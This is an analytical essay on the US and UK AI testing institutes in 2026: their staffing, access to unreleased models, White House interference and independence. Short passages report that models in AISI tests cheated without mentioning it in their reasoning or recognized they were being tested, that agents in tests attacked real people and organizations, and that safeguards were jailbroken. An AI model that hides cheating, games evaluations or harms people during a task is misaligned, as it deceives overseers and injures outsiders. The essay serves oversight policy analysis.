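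CAISI's funding stayed level in 2026, but it lost two directors and its head of safety. In April the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office, resigned in July after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman then became the centre's acting head while remaining director of NIST. Paul Christiano, the head of safety, left at about the same time as Fall.

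I suspect that Christiano's departure did more damage to the centre's testing than either change of director. 

Testers can work for a while without a permanent director, and Transformer reports that they did, but an institute still needs someone to set priorities and persuade good candidates that it has a future. AISI has had only an interim director since September 2025 and has kept producing results. A researcher of Christiano's standing is much harder to replace, especially in a small team. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which would mean CAISSI has fewer than 70 people if both counts include all staff.

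CAISSI was already the less visible partner before Fall and Christiano left. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI. This is only suggestive, because companies choose what to include and CAISSI may have findings it can't make public.

### How many models can a team test?

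Suppose that a proper evaluation takes ten people six weeks, or 60 person-weeks, to set up the model, run the tests, read the transcripts and test again after the developer's fixes. The institute has 40 people for this work, while its other technical staff build new tests and do research. Five developers each release four models a year. All these numbers are illustrative.

If each tester works 45 weeks a year, the team has 1,800 person-weeks, enough for 30 evaluations. It has only 20 models to test, so it seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

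However, the institute has to test each model between receiving it and its release. Suppose this gives it two weeks. If all 40 testers work on the same model, they finish it in a week and a half. They can then finish a second model before its release only if it arrived no more than half a week before they finished the first. If the 20 models arrive at random times during the year, and the team skips any it can't finish in time, it will complete about 14.

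| Testers | Notice before release | Models fully tested in time, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 0 |
| 10 | 4 weeks | 0 |
| 40 | 2 weeks | About 14 |
| 40 | 4 weeks | About 19 |
| 60 | 2 weeks | About 19 |

The team of ten could complete seven evaluations a year, but none before the model's release. It would have to test a narrower range of dangers, perhaps only cyberattacks, or publish its results after release. The team of 60 tests nearly everything in time but spends less than half its working year doing so. The spare time lets the team cope when two models arrive in the same week, though a finance ministry might see it as waste. Testers can also use this time to build the next Zero Energy.

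The example is probably too optimistic. Forty people can rarely do in a week and a half what ten people do in six weeks, and some tests take a fixed time regardless of staffing. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy, for example, took almost two days. Releases may also cluster if companies hurry to respond to a rival's new model. But AI could take over more of the transcript reading, and a minor update to a model may not need a full evaluation.

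AISI's budget works out at about £330,000 per employee, including grants and computing. If it went from 40 testers to 60 and expanded everything else in proportion, it would grow from 200 staff to 300 and need about £100 million a year instead of £66 million. It might reach that with the money promised in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks the centre should have closer to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. The US already has a larger technical body in the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre with roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

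These sums are small for a rich country, and a government that wanted a counterweight could afford them. Testing time before release is harder to get, because under voluntary agreements the developers decide how much notice to give. In the example, four weeks' notice instead of two helps the team of 40 about as much as hiring 20 more testers would, at no cost to the taxpayer.

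## Access to unreleased models

Extra weeks of notice help an institute only if the company provides a version of the model worth testing. Access can range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model's weights, and testers learn very different things from each.

### Degrees of access

The *public version* of a model has all its safeguards, and anyone can test it after release. It is the right version for finding out what an ordinary user can get from the model, with or without a jailbreak. But it is a poor guide to what the model can do, because testers can tell little from a refusal about whether the model would have succeeded. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has smaller AI systems called *classifiers* that watch for dangerous cyber requests. When they block a request, it goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying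 Fable 5* (2026). Users are notified, but a tester who missed the notice would attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5.

Testers who get an early version of a model can find problems while the developer can still change it. In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before people use the models widely. However, an early version's safeguards may be unfinished. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, so a test at the start of that month could have missed much of what they built.

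A *version without safeguards*, or with weaker ones, lets testers measure a model's raw ability. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for a small group of cyber defenders. An institute with both versions can measure what the model can do and how much of that ability is still available to ordinary users. Raw ability matters even when the safeguards are good, because someone may get past them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that by December 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

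Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers can't see the raw reasoning of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models*. A tester who can read it may notice that the model has recognized that it is being tested, or that it is planning a shortcut that wouldn't show in its score. The reasoning is incomplete evidence, though, because models that cheated in AISI's tests often didn't mention it there.

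With the *weights*, testers can run the model on their own machines, train it further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge, and study the calculations inside it. They can also keep their questions secret from the developer, which is harder when the model runs on the developer's servers. CAISI could do all this with GLM-5.2, but companies with closed models rarely share their weights, partly because anyone who stole a copy would have the whole product.

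*Internal models* are models that a company uses itself and may never release. Pre-deployment testing can miss them because there is no release date to trigger it. Such a model could still help build its successors, misbehave on the company's own computers or be stolen. The private evaluator METR has staff inside Anthropic who can examine some of these risks, but the institutes' agreements mainly cover models due for release.

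### What the voluntary agreements promise

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other parts of government take part, which matters because the leading experts on nuclear weapons work outside NIST. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

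In return, the companies get findings they can use to improve their products. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum notice before a release and no penalty for withholding a model. No law requires companies to take part, so one can in effect leave by not sending its next model. The government can also reopen the terms. It renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. A spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

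Promises to give the British institute access to unreleased models have been unreliable almost from the start. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access.

Confidentiality makes it hard to find out whether this has improved. Companies have good reasons to keep unreleased products secret from rivals, and the British government keeps many of those secrets for them. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI their latest models before release, as Google had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's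 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is more open when the news is good. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Parliament therefore can't tell which companies keep their promises. AISI could largely fix this by publishing, after each release, the date it received the model and the kind of access it had. This would reveal few trade secrets.

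### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for the industry.

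The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review. They had to create a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold, and the order calls these "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and government can choose together. The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

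The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. CAISI has a smaller role than its title of lead evaluator suggests, because the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the design and only requires them to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

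Officials can't use the order's section on frontier models to justify a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though Congress could still create one. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared the new review with a mandatory requirement introduced under Joe Biden that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The two are only partly similar, because Biden's order made developers report the results of their own safety tests, whereas Trump's invites them to hand over the model.

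The arrangements soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

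The government later began approving the lists of organizations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called this voluntary too, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A company that has seen the government switch off a competitor's product may not feel free to refuse a request.

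TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that officials met technology leaders in August to settle the details of the review, which would apply only to closed models. That excludes open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration also declined to publish its framework, and that organizations on the left and the right wrote to ask for it.

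### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to vetted American organizations. AISI was not among them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Fable 5.1, a more widely available version, had the same underlying model but stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it had lost access to the version that would have let it measure the model's most dangerous abilities.

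Anthropic didn't explain the decision. It had previously written on its policy page that it submitted its systems to both the American and British institutes before release and wanted independent evaluation to become standard practice. In its launch announcement, it said only that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

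The British government played down the loss. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. Henry de Zoete, who was running AISI, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled AISI out. He added that AISI was in daily contact with the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.

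On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request the next day. The request was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety, Business Standard reported.

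The security reason is serious. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives its first users a head start in repairing them, and every additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so delaying AISI's access also delays their defence. The official's claim that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model" is harder to accept. AISI had received Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so either the Americans had already finished testing all three or the policy was newer than the official implied.

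Waiting for the American review to finish could also leave AISI with no time to test a model before release. Suppose a developer allows 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If the American review takes all 30, AISI gets the model on the day of release. If it takes 20, AISI has ten days, slightly less than the week and a half that 40 testers needed for one model in the earlier example. Testing the model at the same time would give both governments the full 30 days.

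On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped its request, allowing American developers to share models with AISI before release again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. In a speech the next day he partly credited a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

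Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models that AISI was testing, so his announcement did not make clear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reported that he was confident AISI could test the latest generation of models, but said that a country dependent on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

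| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, after the White House's request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes |

It remains unclear who was responsible for Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to a White House request, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. If Anthropic acted by choice, a British law requiring access would probably have worked, at least if the company wanted to keep selling its models in Britain. If it acted on an informal American request, such a law would have given it a reason to refuse that request. But a formal order like the June export controls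 would have left Anthropic with contradictory legal duties, and a company based in San Francisco would almost certainly obey Washington, so a British law could not entirely rule out another loss of access.

### Whether compulsion would sour cooperation

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI would need legislation to gain a right to see models. Ministers have been reluctant to discuss such legislation. When asked in a parliamentary question in October 2025 how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public, Narayan described AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

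Requiring access by law might damage the cooperation AISI already gets. A law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers helpful. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government tests, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and technical staff to work beside the testers. Much of this would be hard to write into a statute. A company that expected its answers to be used as evidence against it might provide only the legal minimum and have its lawyers answer every question.

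The EU's experience gives some support to this worry. PPC Land reported that the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, did not announce an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos until 1 June, almost two months after the model's launch. AISI, which has no legal powers, had published its findings on the model in April. But AISI also had more experienced testers and an older relationship with the company, and either could explain the difference.

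Anthropic's behaviour that summer suggests that a company can cooperate with a government that also compels it. Anthropic made its promises on the day the government lifted the export controls, which had kept the company's best products off the market for 18 days. It may have been seeking goodwill. Anthropic had objected strongly to the way the government acted, but not to legal powers as such. It wrote that the rules for government involvement should be in "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

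Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. American law requires airlines and pilots to report accidents. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, which the aviation regulator generally can't use to punish them. The voluntary reports keep coming partly because they go to a body that doesn't issue fines. A law on AI testing could similarly let companies share extra information with an institute's researchers on the understanding that enforcement staff would see it only in an emergency.

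The legal minimum could be fairly short. It might require companies to provide the version they intend to release, a copy without safeguards, the model's written reasoning and a fixed period of notice. The law would have to specify the version precisely, since AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could do things the first one couldn't. Companies could still offer more, such as model weights or their engineers' time. Several American bills would compel some form of access.

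A greater danger is that companies would treat the minimum as a maximum. In the earlier example, five developers each release four models a year, and 40 people are available to test them. If four developers voluntarily give four weeks' notice and the fifth shares nothing, the team can test nearly all of the 16 models it receives. If a law then requires two weeks' notice from everyone, and the four developers cut theirs to match, the team would test about 14 of the 20 models, including on average roughly three from the fifth developer.

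The institute would do slightly less testing in total and have less time for each model. A government that mainly wanted early warning of what AI can do might prefer to keep the voluntary system. But if the institute is supposed to restrain the least cautious developers, the three extra evaluations are worth more than the ones it loses, because a developer that shares nothing is probably the one that most needs testing.

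## Independence from governments and from companies

Even if a law made every developer hand over its models for testing, the results would be worth little if a government or company could interfere with them. A minister might suppress an embarrassing finding. An institute might judge a company too leniently because that company supplies the models, some of the methods and many of the staff. Both risks bear on the last premise of the argument for a counterweight, that a stronger institute would be more accountable than the company leaders it restrains.

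An institute's independence is hard to judge as a whole, but outsiders can check who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget, who chooses what it tests, who may publish, and where its staff come from and go next.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | An official of the science department; only interim heads since September 2025 | The White House forced out one director in April 2026; the director of NIST has filled in since July |
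| Budget | Ministers set it, often for several years at a time | Congress sets it each year |
| Choice of tests | Staff choose, within a remit that ministers can change by letter | Staff choose, within a mandate from the Commerce Secretary; the head of the NSA decides which models fall under the June 2026 order |
| Publication | Frequent, but with no legal right to publish | White House officials halted reports on models in June 2026 |
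| Staff | Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ | A former head of safety came from OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Neither institute has much formal independence. CAISI's funding is better protected, because Congress controls its budget and members of both parties support it. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law, as FedScoop reported.

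AISI has had more freedom in practice than its legal position suggests. It even published an account of how agents in its own tests had attacked real people and organizations. But that freedom depends on custom, and the American centre lost a similar freedom in about a week.

### CAISSI and the White House

President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. Within days, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. White House officials had already made the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some in the administration thought that Cairncross was trying to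 gain control of model testing, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, and six days later a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, which CAISI (2026) updated in August. Both reports assess Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on the centre's page, according to NIST. So the centre kept reporting on foreign competitors for a while, but not on the companies that a counterweight would have to restrain.

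Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In his 2025 AI plan, Trump told the centre to check these models for Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the party, cited reports that the latest assessments omitted these checks. In a letter of 13 August, he asked the Commerce Secretary whether the centre would test for propaganda in future, and how the Secretary justified the halt, the removal of the announcement and the loss of two directors.

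Congress had started asking before August, the date the Associated Press gives, and the complaint was not partisan. On 26 June the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a larger role for the NSA but thought the centre's public reports helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors. The evidence is much stronger for Collin Burns than for Chris Fall, whose appointment the Commerce Department described as temporary from the start. The White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A director who has just left a developer has a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of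 decisions about that developer. Some officials instead attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

In October the White House moved closer to running the centre itself. It planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarized a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

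The October plan is consistent with the informal reporting to a White House office that Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described in November. The article's sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre was never legally independent of the president, since it belongs to a department he controls. But the change removes the layers of officials between a test result and the White House. Cairncross helped halt the centre's reports, and his office asked companies to keep new models from AISI until the Americans had tested them. He would now also supervise some of the testers. An official in that position could discourage a test if he didn't want its findings to come out.

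Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has become the president's chief AI official. He leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments treat model safety as a matter of executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

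Some people think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press noted. The centre lacked prominence in June, when the government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but its results had little influence, according to Transformer. The decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre needs more resources, so at least one of its new supervisors might argue for them.

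An institute can have close ties to government and still publish its findings, as AISI has continued to do. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a newly discovered weakness could help criminals exploit it. But AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, cost and running time on Zero Energy within weeks of the model's release, which gave the public useful information without helping attackers much. If the White House wants to raise the centre's standing, publishing similar results would be an easy way to start.

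### Company influence

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a public body bends towards the interests of those it oversees. George Stigler, the economist who doubted Galbraith's theory of countervailing power, gave the classic account in 1971. An industry cares much more about the rules that govern it than individual members of the public do, so it organizes and usually gets its way. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials may come to share the outlook of the people they deal with every day.

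The institutes have hired many people with ties to the technology industry. Jade Leung of AISI used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. When the government chose Hogarth to lead the original taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. That dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but selling shares doesn't remove personal ties or change opinions.

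Paul Christiano's career shows that these ties can become complicated without anyone behaving badly. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later led safety at the American centre, and still advises the centre. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and on a committee that governs the company's safety and security practices, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures.

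The centre tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. As an adviser, Christiano could in principle influence a judgement on OpenAI or learn something confidential about Anthropic's next model, but there is no evidence that he has done either. He isn't an OpenAI employee. He gave the lectures as an individual and used them to warn of an AI takeover, which an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to do. His place on the committee may well make OpenAI more careful.

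But a conflict of interest comes from a person's position, and good character doesn't remove it. Keeping him out of the centre's work on OpenAI and its direct competitors would solve most of the problem, provided the centre told the public.

Companies can also influence how an institute tests. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would have the centre develop some of its methods with the firms it measures, including ways to track *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will usually be a developer. The developer could exert this influence without corrupting anyone, by repeatedly suggesting sensible tests that its own models pass.

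Groups other than companies have had less say. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts the American institute's original mission, which included work with universities and civil society, with its 2025 role as industry's main contact. Oduro traces the shift back to the institute's start. The working groups proposed at NIST's first workshop on the institute, in November 2023, included one on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security.

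An institute without legal powers also has to keep the companies' goodwill, since an offended company could stop sending its models. AISI's record is fairly reassuring on this point, because it has published many unflattering findings about companies' models and developers have continued to work with it, although outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened other findings.

OpenAI's support for the American centre is harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reported that in June 2026 the company was talking to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI may value competent testing, prefer a small civilian body to the NSA, or both. The stronger centre it proposed still could not have blocked a release.

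Those who defend hiring institute staff from AI companies usually argue that the expertise barely exists elsewhere. Khan agrees that the government lacks the developers' talent and methods, but thinks it could acquire them, and that joint development would be faster but isn't necessary. The argument for hiring from developers is still strong for now, because an institute that refused to do so would need the developers to explain their own models, which seems to lead more directly to capture than employing people who have left.

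Most governments manage such conflicts through *recusal*, which means that officials stay out of matters in which they have a personal interest. American ethics rules already keep federal employees out of many matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. In the earlier example of an institute with 40 testers and five developers, suppose that four testers had recently come from each developer. Recusal would take a tenth of the team off each model, which the institute could manage. It would be harder for senior staff, because a chief scientist can't easily stay out of testing a leading company's models.

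A *cooling-off period* makes officials wait before taking certain jobs. It reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it also deters applicants. Few specialists would join for the short tours of duty that Kratsios wants if they then had to spend two years outside the industry. A narrower rule could let testers return to research at once but bar them from dealing with the institute on their new employer's behalf.

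Publishing methods is cheaper and does not discourage recruits. Outside researchers can then notice that a test is too easy, or repeat it on a model they can download. The American centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open to public comment, is a good example. Khan sees open consultation as the main safeguard against capture when binding rules are revised. Institutes have to keep some test questions private so that developers cannot train models on the answers, but they can still explain how they wrote the questions.

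### Whether control would only change hands

An institute free of company influence could still be dangerous. If it could block a model and a president could tell it what to do, power would shift from company leaders to one politician. This is a serious objection to using institutes as a counterweight, and events in the United States have made it more than hypothetical.

The government's action against Fable 5 reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic itself had thought the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly, so the government had at least a plausible reason to intervene. The problem was how it intervened. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Democratic senators complained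 of a "black-box" process that could push customers towards Chinese models, and called for a public framework set out in law.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of the objection, because the company was trying to restrain the state. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

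The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under another law, had found that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

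The case partly supports the objection. If the same administration had controlled an institute with the power to block models, it could have delayed the next Claude model on safety grounds. Anthropic might have found that harder to fight than open retaliation, because judges often defer to officials on technical questions.

The government did not need a safety institute to put pressure on Anthropic. The Pentagon used its powers over suppliers, and the Commerce Department used export controls on Fable 5, in which the testers played only a minor part. Keeping the centre weak did not protect Anthropic from either. A trusted, independent tester might even have helped, because how much a developer can influence a model after delivering it is partly a technical question, and the judges could have used a neutral answer.

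People who agree about AI's dangers may still disagree about this case. Those who fear mass surveillance will be glad that Anthropic's leaders held out, but those who think elected governments should decide what their armed forces do may see an unelected chief executive trying to set public policy. The argument for a counterweight began with that same complaint.

A president at least faces voters, Congress and the courts, but those checks work poorly when nobody can see what the government is doing. As of 10 September 2026, the White House had not released its framework for testing frontier models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office refused in November to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit, the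 Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the White House had reached with it after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety documents with their models, but the framework under which the US government reviews those models is not public. The fifth premise therefore does not hold in the United States as of late 2026. It holds better in Britain, where AISI publishes its findings and ministers answer to Parliament, though their answers are not always informative.

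Independence can conflict with accountability. If an institute could block models and nobody could dismiss its head, it would be independent, but it would share the company leaders' main fault, a lack of accountability. It seems better to protect the institute's findings from politicians but leave the decision to stop a model to an elected official, who would have to give reasons in public.

Britain already has a similar arrangement for its public finances. The Office for Budget Responsibility judges the government's plans but sets no taxes. The chancellor can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee, and the law requires it to publish its forecasts.

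Protecting the head of an institute from dismissal would be harder in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not prevent the president from dismissing the single director of a powerful agency at will, although it left room to protect lower-ranking officers with limited duties. A fixed term might therefore protect a head who only reported findings, but it would not protect one with blocking power. It also does not protect an acting or interim head, and both institutes have had such heads for much of 2026.

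A legal duty to publish would probably have made more difference that June, because officials could not have stopped the centre's reports with a simple instruction. Transformer argues more generally that putting the centre's role into law would help protect it from politics. The law could require a summary of every evaluation within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, with the dangerous details in a classified annex for legislators. The Protect Democracy case suggests that an administration might still resist, so someone would need the right to sue.

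Anthropic has won once and lost once in court so far. Courts can also be slow, while the export controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. And courts are more useful to companies than to the public. A developer that can't sell its model has an obvious injury to sue over, but a citizen who thinks the institute has let a dangerous model through would struggle to show the personal harm that American courts require.

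Having several evaluators makes it harder for one government to suppress a finding. AISI continued to publish results on American models when the American centre did not. But this protection failed for a time in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to make AISI wait.

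## What can follow from a bad test result today

Suppose AISI tests a new American model for two weeks before its release. The testers find that it can guide someone with no training in biology through much of the work of making a dangerous virus, and that a skilled attacker needs about six hours to get past its safeguards. They tell the developer, which fixes the gaps they found, decides the remaining risk is acceptable and keeps its release date.

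AISI has no authority to act on a bad test result. The table lists the possible consequences, from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | Who can bring it about today |
| --- | --- |
| Private warning to the company | AISI, CAISSI, the EU's AI Office |
| Publication of the result | AISI, while ministers allow it; CAISSI, if the White House allows it |
| Advice to ministers | AISI in Britain, CAISSI in the United States |
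| Action by another authority | Security agencies, which can warn likely victims; the White House, which can lean on a company |
| Fine | The European Commission; state authorities in California (New York's will follow in January 2027) |
| Order to restrict the model | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls |

No British body appears in the last two rows. Britain's data protection regulator can fine a company that mishandles personal data, but that power doesn't cover helping someone make a virus.

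### Warnings and publication

A private warning works well when the company agrees with the testers, as OpenAI did when it repaired GPT-5. Disagreement is harder to deal with. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told a committee of MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. One company might accept a defence that withstands six hours of expert effort, while another might delay the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

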